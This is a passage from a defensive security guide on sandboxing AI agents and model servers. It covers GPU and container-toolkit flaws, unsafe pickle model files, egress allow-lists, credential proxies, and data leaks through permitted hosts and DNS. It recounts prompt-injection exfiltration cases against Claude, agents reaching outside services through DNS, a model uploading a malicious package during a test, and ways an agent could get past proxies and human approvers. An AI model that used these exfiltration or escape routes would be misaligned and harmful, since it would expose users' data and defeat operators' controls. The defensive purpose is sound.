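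NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. The shared driver is a more pressing problem for most operators. Tenants on the GH200 get their MIG instances in containers, so one driver flaw could expose all of them.

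### Faults in the card's memory

Some attacks don't need a programming error in the driver. A Rowhammer attack accesses memory so intensively that bits change in neighbouring cells. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, to change the tables that control which memory each program may access. An ordinary GPU program could then read other programs' data, including model weights, and it later gained root on the host even though the IOMMU was on.

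The card's error correction was off. Lin and colleagues report that turning it on slows cards of this type by up to 10% and takes 6% of their memory, and that two cloud providers left it off by default. Error correction seemed worth the lost speed and memory until August 2026, when a team at the same university disclosed a Rowhammer attack called GPUThor. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, GPUThor gains root access even with error correction on and affects four workstation cards. No patch existed at the time.

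Error correction still makes an attack more visible. On the A6000, GPUThor forced a reset about every two hours, and within a day the card marked itself for replacement. Operators should therefore treat repeated memory errors as a possible attack. Lin and colleagues did not target the type of memory used in large server cards, and they knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on it. Assigning the card to a virtual machine should also limit the damage, because the driver that *GPUBreach* corrupted would then run in the guest. gVisor probably wouldn't stop such an attack, since it forwards ordinary memory and computing commands.

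### Four flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The toolkit prepares a container with root privileges on the host, so a mistake there can bypass the container's own settings. That has happened repeatedly:

- CVE-2024-0132 is a race condition between check and use, like the runc flaws, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* adds that a specially made image could gain access to the host's files in the default configuration.
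- CVE-2025-23359, rated 8.3, bypasses an earlier fix, as TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* reports.
- CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0, is an untrusted search path, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). This is a weakness in which a program looks for code in a place that an attacker can influence. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) traces it to environment variables that the toolkit failed to restrict before starting a helper.
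- CVE-2026-24260, rated 8.5, is another race condition between check and use. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates its publication to 1 July 2026, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround short of the update.

The affected set-ups depend partly on the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way of describing a device to the container runtime.

| Flaw | Affected toolkit versions | Set-ups | Fixed in |
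|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | Not CDI | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Up to 1.17.3 | Not CDI | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | Only CDI before 1.17.5 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | No exception listed | 1.19.1 |

GCVE's entry for CVE-2025-23266 shows that switching to CDI is a poor substitute for updating. Anyone who had switched to CDI to avoid the earlier flaws was exposed to this one, even on versions where the older mode was safe. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, needs its own update each time the toolkit is patched.

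TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* advises operators to start by patching hosts that run untrusted or public images. It also gives NVIDIA's interim remedy for CVE-2025-23266, disabling the `enable-cuda-compat` helper. If each tenant has a virtual machine with its own toolkit, an attacker who exploits any of the four flaws gets control of that tenant's virtual machine but not the host. This is the main reason to pay for a whole card per tenant.

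### Fast links that bypass the host's firewall

A large model may need GPUs in several machines. These GPUs often exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving either machine's kernel in each transfer.

The kernel is involved only during setup, when it registers an area of the program's memory with the network card and gives the program a queue. After that, the program puts its requests directly into the queue and the card sends them. A host firewall examines packets as they pass through the kernel, so it can't filter this traffic, and neither can the usual network rules for a pod. An operator could block every ordinary connection and still leave a job able to exchange data with a neighbouring machine.

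The card does require a key for each registered area, which protects memory that nobody has offered. It can't stop two cooperating jobs from sharing a key. Separation therefore has to happen in the network or in hardware the workload can't control:

- InfiniBand is a type of network with its own cards and switches. A controller called the subnet manager assigns ports to partitions. The operator should have the switches enforce these, because an intruder on the host might reconfigure its card, and should set a management key so that the host can't reassign partitions.
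- RDMA can also run over Ethernet. The operator then separates tenants with virtual networks and access lists on the switches.
- Some network cards have their own processor and can run a firewall there. This helps only if the host can't change the firewall's rules.

A model that fits on one machine doesn't need RDMA, so the operator can avoid the problem by leaving the RDMA device files out of the model's container.

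### Why loading a model can run code

Weights are tables of numbers, but PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saves them in Python's pickle format, which can store almost any Python object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. Some instructions supply numbers and text, while others import a function by name and call it, because many objects can only be rebuilt by the function that made them.

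The format doesn't limit which functions a file may call. An attacker can write a file that calls a function that executes system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. The commands run with all the access of the loading program, before anyone has sent the model a request.

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that accepts only a short list of functions, and version 2.6 made it the default in January 2025. That April, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a file run code despite the restriction. The mode is worth using, but a program that loads an unknown file still needs a sandbox.

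Safetensors, a file format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, contains no instructions to call functions. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each table's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The program loading the file checks that the positions fit within it and don't overlap.

This protection covers only the weights file. A model's folder may also contain Python code that defines the model's structure, and a loader will run that code if the operator enables `trust_remote_code`. The weights can also have harmful behaviour trained into them. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* lists hidden backdoors and malware among the dangers of imported models. The NSA's advice includes using trusted sources, integrity checks and verified model registries. A matching checksum shows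 that a file is the one its publisher released, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

Scanners for pickle files usually look for calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones. They miss functions that aren't on the list, and they can fail when they parse an unusual file differently from Python. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged because it handled damaged files differently from Python. These scanners also can't detect a backdoor in the model's weights. Scanning is an easy way to reject known malware, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe.

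### Converting an untrusted model without a network

The NSA and its partners advised in 2024 that organisations should inspect imported models in a separate development zone before using them. For a pickle file, an operator can do this in four steps:

1. A download job fetches the file and records its hash. It never loads the file.
2. A separate job with no network loads the file and saves the weights as safetensors.
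3. A clean job opens the result with the safetensors library and compares the tables' names and shapes with the published description of the model.
4. The operator deletes the loading job's environment and tests the converted model.

Docker can run the second job as follows, where `convert.py` is the operator's own script:

```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
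  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 64g --pids-limit 256 --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v /quarantine/in:/in:ro -v /quarantine/out:/out \
  registry.example.internal/converter@sha256:<64 digits> \
  python /app/convert.py /in/model.bin /out/model.safetensors
```

The model file may contain code that nobody has reviewed, so the container should run inside a microVM on a machine without secrets. With `--network none`, hostile code can't send data out or download more software. The command also gives the container no GPU, because converting the file needs memory but very little arithmetic, and without a GPU the code can't reach the GPU driver.

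Hostile code in the original file could interfere with the conversion script and save different weights. The operator can't assume that the converted model matches the original, so they should run any tests on the safetensors file that will be deployed.

### Flaws in model servers

Pickle is also a security risk inside model servers, which sometimes use it to pass data between machines. In April 2025, the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used open-source server, disclosed CVE-2025-32444 and rated its severity 10.0 out of 10. The flaw affected servers that used Mooncake, a system for moving a model's intermediate results between machines, from version 0.6.5 until version 0.8.5 fixed it. These servers accepted pickle data without a login on a port open on every network interface, so anyone who could reach the port could run code on the server.

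A sandbox with no egress would have prevented the intruder from connecting to outside machines, downloading tools or calling other internal services, but it would not have kept the intruder out of the server. The server also still has to answer requests, and an intruder can put stolen data in the answers. Limits on the rate of outbound data can slow this down. An inbound rule would have worked better here, because only the machines that served the model together needed to reach the Mooncake port.

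Read-only weights also matter when an attacker tries to change the model. In August 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers used a flaw in the NemoClaw assistant to reach a model server called Ollama and persistently change how the model behaved. They used DNS rebinding, in which a seemingly harmless host name later leads to an internal address. Blocking the server's outbound connections would not have prevented this, because the request was inbound. If the server had been unable to write to its stored models, the change probably wouldn't have survived a restart.

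Monitoring tools also open network ports. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 2,000 servers on the internet offering data from NVIDIA's GPU monitor without a login. Hundreds were also vulnerable to CVE-2026-47483, which could let an outsider exhaust the monitor's memory and perhaps slow the models on the same machine. A firewall would have kept outsiders from the port, and a memory limit would have contained much of the effect on the models.

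Updates are also necessary. NVIDIA's Triton model server received security fixes in May 2026, according to OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued another notice about it in September.

### Where to put the example model server

The earlier table for the example model server had two outbound rows, one for the weights store and one for the log collector. The operator can remove both. A separate job copies the safetensors file to a disk and checks its hash before the server starts. The server writes its logs to standard output, and a collector on the host picks them up. The server then only has to accept requests from the gateway.

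This Kubernetes policy admits one port and blocks every connection that the server tries to open:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: model-server
  namespace: model-servers
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: request-gateway
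    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

The policy lists "Egress" as a type but gives no egress rules, so it permits no outbound connections, though replies to the gateway still pass. It works only if the cluster's network software supports such policies. It doesn't apply to RDMA, so the pod gets no RDMA device.

The rest of the pod follows the agent's configuration, with three changes:

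- It requests a GPU with `nvidia.com/gpu: 1` among its resource limits.
- It mounts the weights with `readOnly: true`. The stricter admission policy for agents permits only empty temporary volumes, so the server needs its own namespace, with a policy that also permits this one disk. The disk can't be an NFS share if the pod has a user namespace.
- It has no deadline, and Kubernetes restarts it after a failure.

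The pod also needs no cloud credential, because the copying job has already fetched the weights. Removing keys from the pod's settings isn't enough, because cloud providers commonly supply credentials to any program on a machine through an internal network address. The operator should also give the machine an account with no access to storage and confirm that requests to that address from inside the pod fail.

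A model server that is the only workload on its machine can run in a hardened container, provided the driver and toolkit are current. If the hardware is shared with other customers, the server's virtual machine should have a whole graphics card to itself. An intruder who takes over the server can still falsify answers and leak weights through the gateway, so the gateway has to run on another machine and keep its own record of the traffic.

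## Building the outbound allow-list

The coding agent's pod can still connect to any address on the internet. For the model server, one rule that blocked every outbound connection was enough. The agent has to fetch code, install libraries and call a model, so its operator needs a list of permitted destinations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Block everything, leaving the sandbox a single route, to a proxy.
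2. Run a typical job and record which destinations it tries to reach.
3. Permit the fewest destinations that still let the job finish.
4. Enforce the list somewhere the workload can't change it.

### From a trial run to a short list

The trial should use a harmless project and invented credentials, because the operator doesn't yet know what the job will contact. The safer method is to keep blocking outbound traffic, read the log of refused connections and add one destination at a time. This is slow because a program often stops at its first failure, before it tries to reach the other destinations it needs.

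NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* recommends this method for OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for sandboxed agents. For rules about individual requests, the guide recommends starting in `audit` mode, which logs violations but forwards the traffic, and switching to `enforce` once the rules look right. Because `audit` is the default, these request rules block nothing until an operator switches modes.

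The allow-list does not cause every failure in a trial. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that they could not reach servers even with internet access turned on. One reply pointed out that Node, a JavaScript runtime, has to be configured to send requests through the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy setting tries to connect directly and fails because the direct route is closed. The operator should fix the program's settings and leave that route closed.

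The log usually includes destinations the job didn't need, because many tools check for updates or report usage statistics. Anything without a reason in the reach table stays off the list. Ready-made lists are convenient for starting a trial but are also too broad to keep. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset of 71 domains for Codex's cloud tasks, including `google.com` and `azure.com`. If these entries cover subdomains, `azure.com` includes machines that any Azure customer can rent. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing `github.com` also allows access to whatever its users have uploaded.

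The final step is to enforce the allow-list. Programs can ignore an environment variable that tells them to use a proxy, so the proxy must be the only network route out of the container. The rules must also be stored where the agent can't change them, not in a settings file in the project folder.

OpenAI (2026) enforces Codex rules for its employees through managed settings that they can't override. The published example permits OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login page and requires approval for unlisted domains. It explicitly denies `pastebin.com`, a text-sharing site, so that employees can't approve it.

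Operators should be careful when copying example policies. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) shows a managed policy that allows two entries and denies `*`. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, deny rules always override allow rules, and `*` is valid only in allow rules. The example would therefore either fail to load or block everything.

### What a filter can read at each level

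A filter can act at several stages of a connection. Each later stage gives it more information, and costs more.

| Level | What the filter can check | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Destination address, port, protocol | Other sites at the same address, and all content | Upkeep as addresses change |
| Name lookup | The host name a program asks for | Connections to an address the program already has | Low |
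| Start of encryption | The host name in the opening message | A different host named inside the encrypted request | Some clients fail |
| Full request | Method, path, headers and content | Data disguised as a normal request | Privacy, breakage, a new target |

The workload supplies the host name in the opening message and can misstate it. Some large hosting networks route requests by a second host name inside the encrypted part, so a workload can show the filter a permitted name and reach a different site on the same network. A newer extension, encrypted ClientHello, hides the name in the opening message.

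Ghosh explains that the proxy in Tracekit Box, the microVM sandbox described earlier, forwards an encrypted connection only if the opening message contains exactly the host name that the workload requested from the proxy. The proxy refuses encrypted ClientHellos, and this may break tools based on the Chromium browser. It cannot detect a mismatched host name inside the encrypted request unless it decrypts the request.

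### What decryption costs

A proxy that decrypts a connection presents the workload with its own certificate in place of the destination's. The workload accepts this certificate only if it trusts the authority that signed it, so the operator has to install that authority's certificate in the sandbox.

Programs keep their lists of trusted certificate authorities in different places. OpenShell sets six environment variables to cover Node, Deno, Python's usual web library, curl, Git and programs that use a common system setting. Java normally has its own list and must be configured separately. Whatever the operator installs, connections will fail if the program accepts only one particular certificate or has to identify itself with its own. NVIDIA provides an exception that relays such traffic unread, but the operator then loses the request rules for that destination.

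The proxy also has access to everything the workload sends, including source code, prompts and passwords, and may record it in its logs. If a person uses the same machine, their private traffic may pass through the proxy too. The operator should therefore decrypt traffic only where a rule depends on its content, and keep request bodies out of the logs.

Whoever steals the authority's private key can impersonate other sites to any program that trusts the authority. Tracekit Box limits this risk by creating a new authority for each sandbox and restricting it to the hosts whose traffic the proxy has to read. The proxy must also check the real server's certificate, because the workload no longer can.

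A decrypting proxy has to interpret hostile input, and new code that does this tends to have flaws. Ghosh reports nine findings from automated testing of Tracekit Box, six of them in the proxy, and fixed them all. The worst was an inconsistency between the code that checked a request's destination and the code that forwarded it, which could have sent a real key to the wrong site. Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor were dependable, but the allow-list proxy its engineers had written themselves failed. An operator with a choice should prefer a proxy that many others have already tried to break.

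### Why address rules go stale

A public service may change its addresses at any time. In *IP egress ranges*, OpenAI lists the addresses its products use to connect to customers' systems, and tells customers to fetch the file regularly and update their lists. Outbound rules need the same upkeep. If a permitted service moves to a new address, the job breaks. The old address stays on the list, and the hosting company may reassign it to a stranger.

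Kubernetes' standard NetworkPolicy can match pods, namespaces, address ranges and ports, but not host names, so Podala Narasimha considers it insufficient for external services. Policies can only add permissions, so no policy can forbid what another permits, and a carelessly written second policy in the same namespace can allow traffic the first was meant to block. Kubernetes also exempts traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on from these policies.

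Cilium, a widely used network plug-in for Kubernetes, adds policies that contain host names. It enforces one as follows:

1. The pod looks up a name. Cilium redirects the lookup to its own DNS proxy, which refuses names that aren't on the list.
2. The proxy passes a permitted lookup to the cluster's DNS server and notes the addresses in the reply.
3. Cilium adds those addresses to the pod's rules in the kernel, then delivers the reply.
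4. The pod connects, and the kernel compares the destination with the permitted addresses. Once the DNS record has expired and no connection uses the address, Cilium removes it.

Updating the allow-list as a site's addresses change keeps it current, but the final check is still by address, so the workload can also reach other sites that share that address. Many published examples also allow DNS lookups of every name and restrict only the connections, so an operator who copies one leaves DNS open as a way to send data out. Google's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services have their own policies for allowing sites by name.

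DNS rebinding can also defeat a filter that looks up a name once to check it and again to connect. Tracekit Box looks up the name only once and connects to the address it checked. OpenAI calls Codex's check "best-effort" and advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level.

### Routes that are easy to forget

A list of web hosts says nothing about several other ways out of a sandbox:

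- **IPv6.** Some firewalls keep separate rules for the newer internet addresses, and an operator may write only the older kind. An IPv4 address can also appear inside an IPv6 one. Tracekit Box converts such addresses before checking them, yet testing still found that a blocked IPv6 range did not block the IPv4 addresses it covered. If the job doesn't need IPv6, the operator should switch it off in the sandbox.
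- **The cloud metadata address.** The internal address from which programs can get cloud credentials is usually 169.254.169.254. Ghosh lists further addresses that other providers or newer networks use. Tracekit Box refuses all of them even if somebody puts one on the allow-list.
- **The cluster's control interface.** Podala Narasimha gives the agent's pod no route to the Kubernetes API. If an agent must change the cluster, it asks a separate tool server, which holds the credential and applies its own rules. A coding agent needs neither.
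- **Direct DNS.** A lookup carries the requested name to a server run by the domain's owner, so a workload can send data in the name itself. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot this way.
- **Private links.** Office VPNs and direct connections between cloud networks often bypass the internet firewall. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet.
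- **The host itself.** Tracekit Box refuses the addresses it finds on its host's network cards. On many cloud machines the public address isn't on any card, so the operator has to add it by hand.
- **Traffic that isn't web traffic.** Docker's sandboxes block UDP, which DNS and some video and web connections use, unless the operator turns it on, and always block ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`. Programs on one machine can also talk through Unix sockets, which are files and need no network address. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the filter that blocks them is an optional extra, according to Anthropic's documentation.

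The best place for DNS is on the proxy's side of the boundary, so that the sandbox has no resolver. The proxy should look up a name only after approving it, because a lookup before approval would already have sent the name out. If a program must do its own lookups, the operator can provide an internal resolver that answers only for names on the list and block every other DNS server.

OpenShell treats private addresses more flexibly than Tracekit Box. An internal service's hostname can resolve to a private address if the operator lists it by its exact name, but not if it only matches a wildcard entry. This lets an agent use an internal package server without opening the rest of the office network to it.

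### Package mirrors, methods and paths

A sandbox that installs libraries from public registries needs many hosts on its allow-list. A package mirror, an internal server with copies of approved packages, reduces them to one. It also lets the operator hold back new releases for a few days. Willison's *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* describes a malicious package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded to the Python registry during a test. Automated scanners got it removed after about an hour, so even a one-day delay would have kept it off the mirror. Because the delay also holds back urgent security fixes, staff need a quick way to release those early.

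The sandbox must not be able to write to the mirror, or one compromised job could pass software or instructions to the next. Many mirrors also fetch missing packages on request. Such a mirror needs tight outbound rules of its own, because the sandbox can reach other hosts through it. OpenAI's compromised package service had this role. Ghosh gives a similar warning about Go's public module proxy, which fetches each module from whatever host appears in its name.

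A proxy that reads full requests can allow access to only part of a service. Docker's rules can match a request's path, query parameters and method, such as GET for retrieving data or POST for sending it. For a package mirror, allowing only GET and the related HEAD method on the download paths blocks uploads, as well as the administration and token functions that GitLab recommends closing.

A request's HTTP method doesn't always show what the request does. Git normally uses POST to fetch code, so the setting in Codex's cloud service that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS probably breaks an ordinary `git fetch`. Many web services use GraphQL, a query language in which reads and deletions often go to the same path with the same method. OpenShell can inspect such requests and apply rules to the operation they name. Restricting methods also doesn't stop a GET request from carrying data out in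 its URL.

### Proxies that hold the real credential

If the sandbox holds a key, a hostile program in it can copy the key and use it elsewhere. A credential-holding proxy prevents this the way Airlock does. The sandbox gets only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to approved hosts. Willison found this design in the hosted service Deno Sandbox and in tokenizer, a tool from the hosting company Fly.

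Tracekit Box is stricter about where a key may go. The operator ties each key to exact host names and to one header, the labelled request field that normally carries the key. If the proxy reads a request with the placeholder anywhere else, it blocks the request. The proxy also removes the key from the server's replies, in case the server repeats it. In Ghosh's test, a request with the placeholder in the right header succeeded, and one with it in another header failed.

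OpenShell does something similar for model calls. The agent sends them to the made-up host `inference.local`, and the gateway outside the sandbox adds the key and forwards them. NVIDIA advises against adding the model provider's real host to the allow-list as well, because the agent could then reach it with a stolen key.

Hiding the operator's key doesn't stop an outsider from giving the agent a key to the outsider's own account at a permitted service. Anthropic met this problem in Claude Cowork and added a decrypting proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the caller's behalf. A credential proxy should therefore discard any credential the sandbox supplies and add the approved one.

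The agent can still misuse its authority while the session lasts, because the proxy adds the key to any request the rules permit. If the key can delete a repository, the rules have to block deletion requests. It is better for the operator to issue a key without that permission.

### Four designs compared

The four systems below all start from default deny but differ in what happens next. Codex has two rows because it works differently on a user's computer and in OpenAI's cloud.

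| System | Before anyone adds a rule | What a rule can match | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandbox-runtime | No network access | Host name | Unix-socket filter is optional on Linux |
| OpenShell | Every destination blocked | Program, host and port; optionally method, path or operation | Request rules only log by default |
| Codex, local | No network access | Host name | Turning the network on without the proxy permits everything |
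| Codex, cloud | Agent offline, set-up online | Domain and method | Set-up has internet access and secrets together |
| Tracekit Box | Unlisted connections wait for a person | Host and port | Most encrypted connections stay unread |

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the open-source program behind Claude Code's sandbox, is the simplest option. On Linux, a relay carries the agent's traffic to a proxy that filters by host name. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in versions before 0.0.16, which did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the list of permitted domains was empty. Operators who chose this setting, the strictest one, were the least protected. They could have noticed the flaw by trying one connection that should have failed.

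OpenShell's rules specify the program as well as the host. The proxy uses the kernel to identify the program file that opened a connection, and blocks the connection if that file has changed since its first use. This stops an unknown program from using a route meant for Git, but doesn't stop the agent from running Git. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* states that file and process rules stay fixed for the life of a sandbox, but network rules can change while it runs. An operator can therefore remove a destination during a task.

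NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) gives an example allow-list that permits GitHub for `git` and `gh`, and the Python registry for installing packages. The GitHub entries specify only hosts and ports, which NVIDIA itself lists as a common mistake. Under OpenShell's rules, the proxy relays traffic for such entries without reading it, so a misled agent with an outsider's key could push code to the outsider's repository.

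In Codex's local settings, one setting turns on the network and another turns on the proxy that restricts it. If only the first is on, the agent has unrestricted network access. In the cloud version, set-up scripts run with full internet access and the task's secrets. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, which protects them from the agent, but a malicious package that runs its installer during set-up could steal them.

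In Tracekit Box, a connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. An agent could wear that person down with requests, so Ghosh caps them at 30 a minute and 16 at a time. That is still far more than anyone can judge carefully. A stricter mode, which refuses unlisted hosts immediately, is better for unattended jobs.

Ghosh says he knows of no rival sandbox that lets the agent use its credentials while keeping them outside the sandbox, but NVIDIA's documentation describes this feature in OpenShell. Most of the evidence about all four designs comes from their makers. Ghosh, who gives the fullest account of testing, has not measured the proxy's speed or tried it against a capable agent told to escape.

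### The coding agent's allow-list

The example agent starts with an empty workspace, fetches the project, runs its tests and returns a patch that a separate program collects. The bug report is part of the task's text. The agent needs three hosts, all outside the cluster:

| Host, port 443 | Permitted requests | Credential added by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| `packages.example.com` | GET and HEAD under `/pypi/` and `/npm/` | Download-only token |
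| `git.example.com` | GET `/team/project.git/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack` and POST `/team/project.git/git-upload-pack` | Read token for this repository, valid for this task |
| `api.model-provider.example` | POST `/v1/messages` | Key for this session |

The package mirror is on the list because the tests need libraries. The list allows only GET and HEAD requests to the mirror, which are enough to install them. The Node installer also tries to send a list of packages for a security check, which this rule blocks, so the image should turn that check off.

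The repository entry permits the two requests Git makes to fetch code from this one project. Pushing uses a different path, `git-receive-pack`, which the proxy refuses. In the earlier reach table, the agent could write draft proposals. The collector now handles the patch, so the agent no longer needs that permission.

The allow-list entry for the model provider is the largest remaining risk, because every request sends parts of the source code to another company. Allowing only one URL path blocks access to the provider's file storage, but it may not block web searches run by the provider, since requests for them can use the same path. The operator should turn off web search in the account's settings or have the proxy reject requests for it.

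The list leaves out public registries because the mirror replaces them. It also leaves out documentation sites and search engines, so the agent will sometimes guess at how a library works. Copying the documentation into the image is safer than giving the agent web access. Update checks and usage statistics are left out because they don't help this job. The list also has no DNS server, metadata address, cluster interface or private network.

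A plain Kubernetes policy can tie the agent's pod to the proxy, because both are in the cluster and the rule needs no host name:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-to-proxy-only
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress-proxy
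    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 3128
```

The pod has no DNS, so its `HTTPS_PROXY` variable contains the proxy's IP address. The image includes the proxy's certificate authority (CA) certificate because the admission policy doesn't allow any volume that could deliver it. The authority should be valid only for the three hosts.

A Cilium policy then limits the proxy:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
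kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: proxy-destinations
  namespace: egress-proxy
spec:
  endpointSelector: {}
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
        k8s:k8s-app: kube-dns
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "53"
        protocol: ANY
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: packages.example.com
        - matchName: git.example.com
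        - matchName: api.model-provider.example
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: packages.example.com
    - matchName: git.example.com
    - matchName: api.model-provider.example
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

If an agent finds a flaw in the proxy and takes it over, the proxy still can't connect to other hosts. But the agent would gain the proxy's credentials and bypass the rules on methods and paths. Running a separate proxy for each task limits the loss to that task's three credentials. The network policies then need a label for each task, so that no agent can reach another task's proxy.

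### Two layers that fail separately

The proxy and the Cilium policy both check the destination. Suppose each fails to stop a forbidden connection in 1% of sessions. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of sessions, or one in 10,000.

The two layers in the example are not independent, because anyone with the cluster administrator's account can change both the proxy's settings and the Cilium policy. Let *c* be the probability that a shared cause disables both layers, and *q* the probability that a layer fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Each layer still fails in 1% of sessions, so *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.01. Both fail with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

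| Sessions with a shared failure | Sessions in which both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 1% |

If only a tenth of each layer's failures come from a stolen administrator's account, both layers fail together about eleven times as often as multiplying their failure probabilities predicts. If all of them do, the second layer adds no protection. Multiplying also underestimates the risk from a determined agent, which can keep trying the second layer once it has got past the first.

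Shared software has the same effect. Two proxies built on the same library misread the same malformed request, and an intruder who takes over a host's kernel defeats any two firewalls running on it. This is why Abdollahi and colleagues kept Airlock's supervisor outside the agent's virtual machine. In Tracekit Box, any process running under the same account as the host program can approve connections, so Ghosh tells operators to run the software that directs the agents under another account.

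For the coding agent, the second check belongs on a firewall outside the cluster, from a different supplier and run by administrators who have no rights over the cluster. It should permit traffic only from the proxy, and only to the three hosts. The package mirror and the repository belong to the organisation and can have fixed addresses, so address rules are enough, but the model provider needs a rule based on its hostname.

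Two sets of administrators then have to approve each new destination, and a job will sometimes break because only one has. Each set should review the request independently, because if both copy the same file, a host listed by mistake will get through both layers.

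## What an allow-list still lets through

The coding agent's allow-list contains three hosts: a package mirror, a Git server and a model provider. Even if the proxy and the outer firewall both enforce it perfectly, data can still leave the sandbox and hostile material can get in, because every entry permits some traffic and the workload determines what that traffic contains.

### Somebody else's account at a permitted site

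An allow-list rule for a host controls where data goes, but not whose account receives it. A large online service keeps millions of customers' accounts at one address, and only the key in a request identifies the account. A filter that checks only the host therefore can't distinguish an upload to an outsider's account from a legitimate upload.

*Claude Pirate*, a security researcher's October 2025 post on Embrace The Red, describes this weakness in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat service. By default, the tool could connect only to package managers and a few other approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. A document with planted instructions could make Claude upload the user's data, including text from earlier chats, through that API to an attacker's account, up to 30 MB at a time.

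The researcher reported this to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it concerned model safety. On 30 October, it confirmed that such leaks are in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Its documentation already warned of the risk and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Watching Claude is weak protection because an upload may finish in seconds.

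The Claude Cowork leak described earlier had the same cause. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) credits Prompt Armor with finding it less than three months after the first report. Anthropic fixed it with a decrypting proxy, which it placed inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could probably switch such a proxy off. The coding agent's proxy runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't have this problem.

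Checking the account only partly solves the problem. The operator has to decrypt the traffic and write a separate rule for each service. Embrace The Red thought other domains on Claude's default list might allow similar leaks. Data sent to the right account can also leak if strangers can read it there, as in a public code repository.

### Data in name lookups

An operator can block every connection to the internet and still leave DNS lookups working. A workload can then send data to a domain's owner by putting it in the name it looks up, and the owner can reply by putting data in the address that comes back. This lets the two sides exchange messages without opening a connection to each other.

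BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, disclosed a DNS leak in AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a cloud service that runs code for AI agents. AWS had advertised the service's "Sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". The sandbox still resolved public domain names, so code inside it could receive commands from an outside server and send data back. Each session ran in a Firecracker microVM, which BeyondTrust praised and did not need to break out of.

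AWS changed its response several times:

- BeyondTrust reported the leak on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later.
- AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, citing "other factors".
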